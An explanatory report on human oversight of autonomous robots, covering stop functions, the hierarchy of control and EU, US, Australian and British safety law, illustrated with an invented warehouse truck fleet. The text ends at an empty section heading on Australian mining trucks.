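# Human oversight and intervention in autonomous robots: stop functions, the hierarchy of control and foreseeable operator misuse

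## What it means for a person to intervene in an autonomous robot

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and moves without continuous human command. Such machines carry goods through warehouses, haul ore, tend fields and handle nuclear material, often with people nearby. A person intervenes by stopping, pausing, redirecting or taking over a robot while it is operating. Intervention is one of several protections, and often the only one left when the others have failed.

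The need for human intervention predates today's machines. In January 1979 Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, and was killed by a machine that was still running. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* lists him as the first human killed by a robot. The rack was part of a five-storey automatic storage system in which one-ton carts on rubber wheels used mechanical arms to store and retrieve castings. According to trial testimony in The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), Williams climbed up to get parts by hand because the system seemed to be giving workers wrong stock counts. Judge Sullivan (1987), writing for the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, said that Williams went in to investigate a malfunction and that a transfer vehicle struck him from behind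 and crushed him. The judge dates the death to 26 January, while the newspaper gives 25 January.

Williams's family sued Litton Systems, which had built the equipment, claiming that it had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded them $10 million, and Litton later settled for less without admitting negligence. Litton said it had supplied a lock-out, a device that keeps a machine from running while someone is inside. According to Levin's opinion for the state's Supreme Court, *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), Litton also maintained that Ford had agreed to train its workers and to keep them out unless the lock-out was on. Both courts refused to make Ford share the cost, on grounds of indemnity law, and neither had to decide whether the lock-out had been off.

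Nothing and nobody stopped the cart. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that half an hour passed before anyone found the body. A stop button at the foot of the rack would probably have made no difference, because nobody was there to see that it needed pressing. Posch also describes the death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker crushed by a robot arm in 1981. Urada's colleagues were there and could see what was happening, but they did not know how to switch the robot off. A dangerous machine needs a means of stopping it and a person who knows how to use that means and is in a position to do so.

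### The basic terms

ISO's robotics vocabulary (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", and autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks from the machine's current state and sensing "without human intervention". The same vocabulary defines an operator as the person who starts, monitors and stops the robot. Autonomy concerns the task, so a robot that needs no help with its task may still need someone who can stop it.

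Definitions of an operator vary. A draft revision from ISO (2025) adds changing parameters and programs to the operator's work. The European Union's machinery safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is broader and includes people who install, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. The broader sense is more useful here because people like Urada get hurt while repairing machines. In this report, an operator is any person who starts, directs, tends or works with the robot. A remote supervisor is an operator who watches one or more robots from a distance and can give them limited orders.

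The running example is an invented fleet of driverless trucks that move goods around a warehouse where people also work on foot. Each truck weighs 1,000 kg loaded and has a top speed of 2 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog. At that speed it has a kinetic energy of ½ × 1,000 × 2² = 2,000 joules, roughly what it would gain by falling 20 cm. One remote supervisor watches each group of twenty trucks, so if she divides her attention evenly, she can give each truck three seconds per minute.

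A hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health, such as a moving one-tonne truck. Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity, so the same truck poses little risk in an empty, locked aisle and much more beside a packing bench at shift change.

A safety function is a machine function whose failure could increase the risk of harm. The trucks' main safety function is to halt when a scanner detects a person ahead. This halt is a protective stop, which the machine's own safety functions trigger. It is not an intervention, because no human acts. The distinction matters legally because the European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as having an autonomous mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. The trucks must not depend on the supervisor to avoid running people down. She deals with whatever the scanner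 cannot detect and the designers did not foresee, such as a load slipping sideways or a truck that has stopped across a fire exit.

A safe state is a condition in which the robot presents no unacceptable risk. As the fire exit shows, standing still does not always qualify. Neither does switching off, since a two-legged robot without power falls over and a gripper without power may drop what it holds. The best-documented cases come from public roads. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which driverless cars stopped as designed and caused trouble by doing so. In 2023, about ten robotaxis halted together in the traffic lanes of a San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, a car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until responders steered the car away. The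 collection draws on news reports and public records, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The incidents show that a robot can follow its fallback procedure exactly and still need a person to move it.

### Four kinds of intervention

An emergency stop is a stop that a person triggers by hand to avert actual or impending danger. The person only has to recognise the danger and reach the button, and need not know what has gone wrong. The European Union's regulation requires the function to be available at all times and in every operating mode, to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and to hold the stop until someone deliberately releases it.

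People are nevertheless reluctant to press the emergency stop. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, attributes this to the expensive interruption and slow restart that can follow, which lead people to let a doubtful process run on or find a workaround. Herrmann reserves the word "intervention" for milder, temporary acts after which the automation continues, and treats the emergency stop separately. Here the word also covers the emergency stop, because the operator has to choose among all of these options, and how easy the milder ones are affects when she uses the stop.

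A pause halts the robot temporarily and leaves it ready to continue. Herrmann gives the example of a driver interrupting automatic parking until a group of small children has gone by. The person has to judge when it is safe to resume, and the machine has to hold its position in the meantime, possibly with its motors still live. Herrmann also describes lorry drivers who switch off a braking assistant near motorway entries because it brakes too readily, and sometimes forget to switch it back on. The proposed remedy is a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, then switches it back on automatically and signals that it is active again. This suits a protective system with a driver at the wheel, but it would be a poor way to end a pause on a driverless truck, because the time could run out before the person who asked for the pause has moved out of the way.

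Redirecting a robot means giving it a new goal or limit, such as another route, a lower speed or an aisle to avoid, while it continues to steer itself. The person must predict how the robot will respond to the order. For that reason, Herrmann ranks changing a rule or threshold as more mentally demanding than taking direct control, which relies largely on habit. The ranking is based on a theory of how people plan their actions, not on measurements, and it may not hold for a supervisor who has been watching nineteen other trucks and must first work out where this one is. The robot must also keep its own protections while following the order, so a truck sent down aisle 4 must still stop for anyone standing there.

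Taking over means that a person controls the robot's movement directly, moment by moment. According to Herrmann, a driver parking a car by hand looks and corrects every 100 to 500 milliseconds. A person controlling a robot remotely needs a current picture and a fast connection, and needs to understand the scene before touching the controls. For this reason, *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, identifies the handover between human and machine as a particular concern. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI in robots, adds that the machine needs a defined transition of control and a time limit on the handover.

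ThriftyDAgger, one system in that survey, defines when control passes between the robot and a human. The robot requests help when several copies of its control policy disagree enough to suggest an unfamiliar situation, or when it estimates a high chance of failing at the task. It takes control back once its intended action matches the human's and the estimated chance of failure has dropped below a second threshold. In one test, ten people supervised simulated robots fitting pegs into holes while also playing a memory game. They did better at both tasks, and intervened less, than with the next-best methods. However, the system doesn't estimate the chance of injuring someone, only of failing at the task, and the survey concludes that human takeover complements physical safety mechanisms and cannot replace them.

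A remote supervisor may not have all four options. The European Union's regulation limits the supervisory function of an autonomous mobile machine to stopping it, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor in the example can halt a truck or send it to a lay-by, but she cannot use that function to drive it round the warehouse. Under the regulation, someone who guides a machine by remote control is a driver, and other requirements apply.

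### Two senses of "hierarchy of control"

The phrase "hierarchy of control" has two meanings. In occupational safety, it is the order in which protective measures must be considered, from removing the hazard down to instructions and protective equipment. In discussions of robots and automation, it can also mean an order of authority among commands, which determines whether the robot follows commands from the supervisor, the worker beside it or its own program.

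The emergency stop shows how much confusion this can cause, because it ranks first among commands but is only a backup among protective measures. Under the European regulation, stop controls have priority over start controls, and the selected operating mode overrides every other mode but not the emergency stop. The regulation also forbids using the emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. A manufacturer who declares that the emergency stop "sits at the top of the hierarchy" may be correct about the wiring, but a customer may take this as a claim about how well the machine protects people. From here on, "hierarchy of control" means only the order of protective measures, and "command priority" means the rule that decides which command the robot obeys when commands conflict.

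### The chain from hazard to restart

For every intervention to work, someone must notice the hazard and decide to act, the command must reach the machine, and the machine must reach a safe state. After that, the machine must not restart until a person or a rule properly allows it.

Every intervention takes time. Suppose a truck is heading at its full speed of 2 m/s towards a worker its scanner has not detected. If the supervisor takes two seconds to notice and one to decide, and the order takes half a second to arrive, the truck travels 7 m before it begins to brake.

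The chance of success behaves in a similar way. If each *p* below is the probability that one link holds, given that the links before it have held, then

*P*(safe state) = *p*(notice) × *p*(decide) × *p*(arrive) × *p*(stop).

If each link works 95 per cent of the time, the product is about 81 per cent, so nearly one attempt in five fails. The product also cannot exceed its smallest factor. If the supervisor notices only half of the dangerous situations, she can intervene successfully in at most half of them, however good the brakes and the radio are. As far as the record shows, Williams's death resulted from a failure to notice the danger. Urada's colleagues noticed at once but could not issue the command.

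It is hard for a supervisor to notice the need to intervene when a robot seems to be working normally. In the experiment in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened on obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was making no progress, while experts waited longer and intervened when they detected inefficiency or failure. Both groups were looking for a robot in difficulty, but a truck that is about to hit someone may show no difficulty and can appear on the supervisor's screen to be working normally.

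Restarting a robot can undo the protection that a stop provided. Under the European Union's regulation, releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not trigger one, and restarting normally takes a separate, deliberate act. After other stoppages, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. A truck that made a protective stop for a passing worker can therefore move on once she has gone. But if she pressed the emergency stop to crawl underneath and free a jammed pallet, the truck must stay still until someone releases the stop and gives a new order to start. The supervisor may give that order remotely only if the area where the truck will move is visible to them, directly or through cameras, and the truck's protective devices are working.

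## What the law requires and who has to prove it

In the European Union, the maker of an autonomous robot must show that it is safe before selling it or putting it to work. In the United States, the main duty falls on the employer whose staff work near the robot, and the employer rarely has to show anything until an inspector visits or someone gets hurt. Australia and Britain place duties on both makers and employers, and their courts can judge both against official codes of practice. The same trucks may therefore need a detailed technical file in Rotterdam but not in Ohio, although a fatal collision would raise much the same questions in either place.

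### The Machinery Regulation

The main European law on robots is the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027. *Webinar*, an announcement by the Swedish research institute RISE, still gave that date in autumn 2026. Until then a 2006 directive applies, and after that dealers may still sell machines that reached the market under it. The regulation's recitals say it was introduced partly because a 2020 Commission report found gaps in how the old rules dealt with artificial intelligence, connected devices and robotics.

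The regulation defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a specific application and a drive system other than human or animal effort. This covers warehouse trucks, factory arms, most mining machines and humanoids working in factories. It also covers groups of machines that work together under common control as an integral whole, so a fleet of trucks under one traffic controller may count as a single machine. If it does, whoever assembles the fleet must assess the risks between trucks, such as one stopping in another's path.

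The Machinery Regulation does not cover farm tractors and road vehicles with their own approval laws, military and police machines, or machines specially built for temporary research use in a laboratory. A driverless tractor goes through tractor approval, but a weeding robot that does not count as a tractor comes under the regulation. A robot for a nuclear installation is exempt only if complying with the regulation might undermine the installation's nuclear safety.

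The maker must ensure that someone carries out a risk assessment. This means setting the machine's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifying the hazards, estimating each risk, deciding whether it needs reducing, and then reducing it in a fixed order of priority. For a machine with some autonomy, the assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from any intended evolution of the machine's behaviour over its lifetime, and the recitals extend this to planned software updates. In the example, the maker would have to consider what a truck does while its supervisor is looking at one of the other nineteen.

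The maker then compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities can ask for this documentation for at least ten years, and for the source code if they need it to check compliance. A maker who learns that a machine does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities at once if the machine endangers anyone. The CE mark is the maker's own statement that the machine complies, and for most machines no outside body has examined the evidence.

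### Who counts as the maker

A warehouse company that builds trucks only for its own use is a manufacturer under the regulation. An importer that sells someone else's trucks under its own brand is also a manufacturer.

A business that buys a robot can also become its manufacturer by making a "substantial modification". Under the regulation, this is a change that the original maker did not foresee or plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. Addressing that hazard or risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

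Suppose the warehouse company installs software that raises the trucks' top speed from 2 to 3 m/s. Each truck's kinetic energy at top speed rises from 2,000 to 4,500 joules. If the faster truck needs another scanner, and adding it requires changes to the safety controls, the company takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the truck again. If the existing protection is still adequate, the change is not a substantial modification and the company does not take on those duties, although it must still provide its workers with a safe workplace under national law.

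### When an outside body must assess the robot

Annex I of the regulation lists machines and components for which the maker's own assessment may not be enough. A notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products, must assess those in Part A. It may examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's whole quality system or verify a single machine. Makers can assess Part B products themselves if they follow harmonised standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the relevant requirements.

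Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in to perform safety functions. Whether the trucks fall under Part A depends on how they detect people.

| What the maker sells | Where it appears | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| A truck that stops by means of a laser scanner and fixed logic | Not listed | The maker |
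| The scanner, sold separately | Part B | The maker, if suitable standards exist and the maker follows them; otherwise a notified body |
| A truck with a built-in camera system that learns to recognise people and stops for them | Part A | A notified body, for the camera system only |
| The same camera system, sold separately | Part A | A notified body |

The table assumes that the camera system counts as "self-evolving", a term missing from the regulation's list of definitions. Intertek (2025), a testing company, takes the term to cover most trained models, even those the maker has frozen before sale, arguing that they evolved in training and that this shows in operation. Intertek sells assessments, so it gains from a broad reading. A narrower reading covers only systems that keep changing in service. The rule on risk assessment gives this reading some support, because it refers to an intended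 evolution during the machine's life, which a frozen network does not undergo.

Official guidance has not settled the matter. According to the *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by IBF Solutions, a software vendor, the Commission had released four chapters of its own guide as of 11 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seating and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The drafting group had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions and was still finishing the one on autonomous mobile machines. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding. With the regulation about to apply, a truck maker with a frozen network would be wise to approach a notified body.

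### What a harmonised standard proves

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. If the Commission has published the standard's reference in the *Official Journal*, the Union's legal gazette, authorities must presume that a machine that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Using the standard is voluntary, and a maker may satisfy the law by other means.

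EN ISO 3691-4:2023 sets safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks, so it is the obvious standard for the example fleet. However, only standards cited in the *Official Journal* give the presumption of conformity, and *I.S. EN ISO 3691-4:2023* (2023), the catalogue entry from Ireland's standards authority, NSAI, warns buyers to check for that citation. The standard is also under revision. *prEN ISO 3691-4* (2026), the entry for the new draft from the Estonian standards body, EVS, names autonomous mobile robots among the trucks covered but lists no directive or regulation that the draft supports. A maker's declaration should therefore give the exact edition, and a customer should look up that edition's status.

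Even complying with a cited standard does not prove that a truck is safe in a particular warehouse. The presumption of conformity applies only to how the maker designed and built the truck, and only to the requirements the standard covers. It does not extend to the customer's decision to put one supervisor in charge of twenty trucks. If a machine meets every requirement but still endangers people, a national authority can order changes to it or have it withdrawn under the regulation.

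### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has special requirements for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and the product falls under a law listed in the Act that requires outside assessment. A learning camera that stops the trucks for people would qualify, but one that only reads pallet labels would not.

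The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, usually the maker, can build them in, specify them for the business that uses the system, or do both.

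The article lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to detect anomalies, remain aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be free to disregard or reverse that output, and be able to intervene or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

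That stop acts on the AI system, while the Machinery Regulation's emergency stop acts on the machine. Switching off the neural network that processes a moving truck's camera images would stop the AI system but leave the truck without camera vision. The reference to a safe state rules out this design, because the truck must also be safe once the network stops.

Article 14 sets no stopping time, no distance and no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. The supervisor in the example could have a working stop button, thorough training and a good manual, and still have only three seconds a minute for each truck. Her employer and the maker would have to argue that this amounts to effective oversight.

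### The 2026 amendment

Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to the trucks. The Act lists product laws in two groups. Products under Section A laws must meet the high-risk requirements directly, whereas for products under Section B laws the requirements apply only through the product's own law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Negotiators reached agreement in May 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the *Official Journal* on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

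The Commission must now add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards or specifications for AI, a maker can gain the presumption of conformity by following those written for the AI Act.

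Trade unions objected to the amendment. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, insisted that the move to Section B "is not a technical adjustment". In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the amendment leaves the rules for machinery unsettled for two years, that nobody knows how fully the safeguards will carry over, and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

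The same amendment weakens the complaint about delay, because it also postponed the high-risk rules for every product in Section A to 2 August 2028, a year later than the AI Act had originally set. A truck maker would have been free of Article 14 until then even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime, as *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes.

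The concern about content is harder to answer. If machinery had stayed in Section A, Article 14 would have applied to the trucks from August 2028 without further legislation. Now the Commission has to draft an equivalent, with some freedom in how to "reflect" the original. The clause that sets the deadline specifies no consequence for missing it.

Supporters of the change wanted to end double assessment, under which the maker of a truck with a learning camera, for example, would have had to satisfy two laws about the same component. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from a technology trade association, put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized firm at up to €600,000 in the first year. ZVEI's *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical industry, quotes the Commission's estimate that a single high-risk product would cost a firm up to €319,000,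 or between €23,850 and €40,400 if the firm can build on existing management systems. ZVEI believes the real costs would be higher.

The wide range suggests that much of the burden lay in setting up management systems rather than in checking the AI twice. The AI Act already allowed firms to build its risk and quality procedures into their existing ones. industriAll Europe asked for evidence that the Act burdened machine makers disproportionately. Industry's cost estimates provide only half of that evidence, because they don't include the value of the protection. The VDMA, which represents German machine builders, pressed for the move to Section B but said it would rather keep the original provisions than accept a compromise that added confusion.

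The amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which still matters for machines because the delegated acts will cover only AI that the Act classes as high-risk. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to a recital, systems intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance do not perform a safety function. A network that plans the trucks' routes to save time has no safety purpose, but it may still qualify because an error could send a truck down an aisle full of people. Ståhl and Romani fear that narrowing the definition further could exclude AI-supported braking.

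### The United States

American federal law has no equivalent of the CE mark for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, has no specific standard for robots. It relies on this general duty and on broader rules about guarding machines and locking them out during repairs. The lock-out rule dates from 1989, ten years after Robert Williams's death.

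Detailed robot standards come from industry. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, from the Association for Advancing Automation, is the American version of the international standard ISO 10218 and covers industrial robots and the work cells around them. The R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, and R15.08-3-2026 addresses the businesses that use them. All are voluntary, and ignoring them is not in itself an offence under federal law.

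Published standards can still be important evidence in a dispute. To prove a breach of the general duty, OSHA must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it. A published standard is good evidence that the industry recognised the hazard and knew of a feasible remedy. An employer that followed the standard has a strong defence, though not a complete one if it knew of a danger the standard did not cover.

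A warehouse in Ohio could therefore start running the example fleet without sending OSHA any proof that the trucks are safe. After a collision, an inspector would probably ask whether the company had assessed its own aisles and crossings, trained its staff and given someone a way to stop a truck. The inspector could use R15.08-3 as a benchmark. The maker would more likely face a lawsuit under state product liability law, as Litton did. Complying with a voluntary standard helps a maker's defense but does not usually end the case.

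### Codes of practice in Australia and Britain

Most of Australia follows a model Work Health and Safety Act, under which businesses must protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty also covers those who design, make, import or supply machinery. A court may treat an approved code of practice as evidence of what was known about a hazard and how to control it, and may rely on the code when deciding what was reasonably practicable. A business can use a different method if it protects people at least as well as the code.

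Western Australia published a code for mobile autonomous mining in 2015, and grain producers and machinery suppliers published one for autonomous field machinery in 2021. An industry's own code gains the special status only if a minister approves it, though a prosecutor might still offer an unapproved code as evidence of what the industry knew. The mining and field machinery codes were not written for warehouses, so the company running the example fleet would look first to the general code on managing the risks of machinery. But a prosecutor could use the mining code to show that ways of separating people from driverless vehicles were already well known.

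British law gives an approved code of practice more force than a voluntary standard. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, if a prosecutor proves that a company failed to follow an approved code on a relevant point, the court will treat the legal duty as broken unless the company shows that it complied in some other way. Breaching the code is not an offence in itself. The Health and Safety Executive's code on the safe use of work equipment is an approved code. BS 8646, a British standard on autonomous machines in farming, also has "code of practice" in its title, but it is voluntary and does not shift the burden of proof.

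The Windsor Framework, a post-Brexit agreement, keeps Northern Ireland under many European product rules. The Machinery Regulation and its 2026 amendment apply there, but the AI Act does not, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Once the Commission has added the AI safeguards, a company selling trucks in Belfast would still have to meet human oversight requirements that originated in the AI Act.

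## The hierarchy of control: which protective measures come first

The Machinery Regulation requires makers to reduce risks in a fixed order, and employers in many countries follow a similar one. Both orders are based on the idea that measures are more reliable the less they depend on people remembering, noticing or deciding something. Human intervention depends on noticing and deciding, so it ranks low, even though the law requires an emergency stop on almost every machine.

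### Five levels and three steps

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the American public health agency, sets out the version most employers know. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, and substitution replaces it with something safer. Engineering controls, such as barriers, keep the hazard away from people. Administrative controls, such as training or limits on who may enter an area, change how people work. Personal protective equipment is gear that workers wear. According to the guidance, the first three levels are preferable because they work "without significant human interaction", while the other two take constant effort from workers and supervisors.

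Machine designers use a three-step method from ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety. The draft second edition (ISO, 2025) lists the steps as inherently safe design, safeguarding with complementary measures, and information for use. ISO lists voting on the draft as closed, but the 2010 edition is still the published one. Annex III of the European Union's regulation sets the same order. The maker must first eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise the risks. It must then take protective measures against the risks that remain, and finally tell users what risk is left and what training or protective equipment they need.

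ISO's draft puts the measures in this order because features built into a machine are likely to keep working, whereas even well-designed safeguards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. The two schemes fit together roughly as follows.

| Employer's level | Designer's step | Example on the trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 1. Inherently safe design | A lifting deck with no gap that could trap a hand |
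| Substitution | 1. Inherently safe design | A lighter truck or a slower motor |
| Engineering controls | Mostly 2. Safeguarding and complementary measures | A scanner that triggers a protective stop |
| Administrative controls | 3. Information for use | Training for staff who enter the truck aisles |
| Protective equipment | 3. Information for use | High-visibility vests |

The match is weakest at the bottom of the hierarchy, where a maker can state in the manual that staff need training but only the employer can train them. ISO's draft therefore distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the residual risk after both the designer's and the user's measures.

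The level of a speed limit in the hierarchy depends on how it is implemented. Limiting a machine's speed through its basic design belongs to step 1, while a device that keeps the machine below a set speed is a protective device and belongs to step 2. CDC lists adjusting the speed of a production line as an administrative control. A limit of 1 m/s on the trucks could be a motor that cannot go faster, a limiter on a faster motor, or a rule that staff select the slow setting. The limiter can fail, and the rule works only if staff follow it.

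### Where human intervention ranks

The emergency stop belongs to step 2, but only as a complementary measure, used in addition to other protection. ISO's draft groups it with equipment for cutting off power and rescuing trapped people. If an emergency stop cannot end the hazardous process quickly without creating new hazards, the draft advises designers to question whether it is the best solution. Annex III also treats the emergency stop as only a backup, and exempts machines on which it would not lessen the risk.

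A stop button works only if someone presses it, and that human action ranks lower in the hierarchy than the hardware. The draft requires designers to allow for the relatively low reliability of training, skill and organisational measures compared with proven technical ones. It also forbids them to substitute people's training, experience or ability for safe design or safeguarding wherever those are practicable. A remote supervisor's vigilance depends on the same human qualities, so it counts as an administrative control. Annex III gives another reason for caution, because its ergonomic principles include "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which describes watching twenty trucks through a whole shift for one dangerous moment.

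Suppose the risk assessment for the trucks lists the hazard "truck strikes pedestrian" and the measure "the supervisor will stop it". The assessor has skipped to the last kind of measure in the hierarchy. To defend the design, the maker would have to show that neither a safer design nor a safeguard could have dealt with the hazard. A customer could disprove that by pointing to any competitor's truck with a scanner.

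A supervisor who is too unreliable to be the main protection can still be useful as a backup. In a hypothetical workplace, a truck and a pedestrian come into conflict 1,000 times a year, and each conflict ends in a collision unless something prevents it. A supervisor who succeeds 81 per cent of the time, as in the earlier illustration, would leave 190 collisions a year. A scanner system that fails once in 1,000 conflicts would leave one. If the supervisor backs up the scanner and the two fail independently, the expected number falls to 0.19 a year, or about one collision every five years. That last figure is optimistic because a supervisor who sees the trucks stop by themselves almost every time may watch them less closely.

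*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, similarly treats oversight as one deliberate layer of a system's safety infrastructure, within a larger structure of staff, managers, organisations, regulators and government. On that view, the manager who assigned twenty trucks to one supervisor shares responsibility for how well she can oversee them.

Intervention ranks low in the hierarchy but is still necessary, because the supervisor has to deal with hazards that the designers did not foresee. Under the hierarchy, designers may not rely on her to cover a known hazard that a fence or a scanner could have dealt with.

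### The warehouse fleet, level by level

The company can eliminate the danger of a collision by keeping trucks and people apart. It does this in the storage aisles, where the trucks bring the goods out and nobody needs to walk in to fetch them. It also moves the time clock and the first-aid cupboard so that no one has a reason to take a short cut through the aisles. It rejects full separation at the packing benches because people unload the trucks there by hand. Routes that never meet eliminate the encounter, while a fence between them is an engineering control and a painted line works only if people stay on their own side.

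**Substitution.** Halving a truck's mass to 500 kg would cut its kinetic energy at top speed from 2,000 to 1,000 joules, while halving its speed to 1 m/s instead would cut it to 500 joules. The company rejects lighter trucks because they would need about twice as many trips to move the same goods, and each trip is another chance of meeting a pedestrian. CDC's guidance calls for comparing the original risks with the substitute's new ones in this way.

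The company also rejects a speed of 1 m/s everywhere. Journeys would take twice as long, so it would need about forty trucks to do the work of twenty, and a lone supervisor would have 1.5 seconds per minute for each. If the trucks slow down only where people walk, and that is a fifth of a 100-metre route, the journey takes 60 seconds instead of 50, and twenty-four trucks can do the work. The company accepts this limit, although it must either hire a second supervisor or deliver less. Each truck must detect its location to slow down in the right places, so the limit depends on a safety function and belongs to step 2.

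**Engineering controls.** A truck moving at 1 m/s can still crush someone against a rack, so the company accepts scanners with protective stops on every truck, including those in aisles meant to be empty. The scanners require nothing of the pedestrian or the supervisor. According to ISO's draft, however, a long or erratic stopping time, or a tendency to throw out material, can rule out relying on detection alone. A truck that skids on a wet floor or sheds its load therefore also needs other measures, such as a dry floor and straps.

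**Administrative controls.** Fitters and cleaners still have to enter the aisles, so the company accepts a rule that only trained staff may go in, and only after the supervisor has halted the trucks there. It keeps the scanners as well, because sooner or later a visitor or someone in a hurry will break the rule. A gate that halts the trucks in the aisle whenever it opens would be better, because it would turn much of the rule into an engineering control.

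**Protective equipment.** High-visibility vests help forklift drivers see people and help the supervisor spot them on camera. They do not soften a blow from a one-tonne truck, and the scanners have to detect a person in a dark coat anyway. The company accepts the vests because they are cheap, but in its risk assessment it claims no reduction in collisions with the driverless trucks.

The company ends up using measures from most levels of the hierarchy. The order determines which measures it must consider first and which it must justify leaving out. It may then combine as many as it needs.

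### When a company may move down a level

The test for moving down the hierarchy differs between makers and employers. In the European Union, Annex III lets makers minimise a risk instead of eliminating the hazard only if elimination "is not possible". It also requires them to come as close as they can to any safety objectives that the state of the art puts out of reach. Neither passage mentions cost. ISO's draft lists cost last among four considerations, after safety, the machine's ability to do its job and its usability. Under the draft, a risk is usually tolerable when further technically and financially feasible measures would no longer reduce it significantly.

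A maker that relies heavily on the last step also risks stricter regulation. The Commission has grounds to move a type of machine into Part A of Annex I if the type presents a serious inherent risk and similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that makers left to training or protective equipment. Every maker of such machines would then need a notified body.

Employers in Australia and Britain must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, a company has to weigh how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, what the company knows or ought to know about it, and what suitable measures exist. It may consider cost only after that, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. British law has used a similar test since the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949.

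The word "grossly" makes the legal test stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would let the company leave out a measure once its yearly cost exceeded the yearly value of the harm it prevents. Under the legal test, the cost must be far greater than that value, and the law sets no figure for how much greater.

Suppose a fence beside the packing benches costs €60,000 and lasts ten years, or €6,000 a year. If it lowers the yearly chance of a serious injury by 0.8 percentage points, and the company values such an injury at €500,000, the benefit is €4,000 a year. The company should still build the fence, even though it costs one and a half times the benefit. Rebuilding the warehouse so that people and trucks use different floors might cost €2 million over twenty years, or €100,000 a year, for a benefit of €5,000 a year. The company could reasonably refuse to do this, because the cost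 is twenty times the benefit, and move on to fences and scanners. These figures are invented, and real estimates of *B* for a new kind of robot would be very uncertain. A company that wants to use the test to avoid a measure should therefore check that its conclusion still holds with a much higher estimate of the risk.

Australia's model regulations are less strict about the order of the middle measures. A company that cannot reasonably eliminate a risk must reduce it by substitution, isolation or engineering controls, in whatever combination works. It may use administrative controls only for the risk that remains, and protective equipment only for any risk left after that.

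### Driverless trucks in Australian mines

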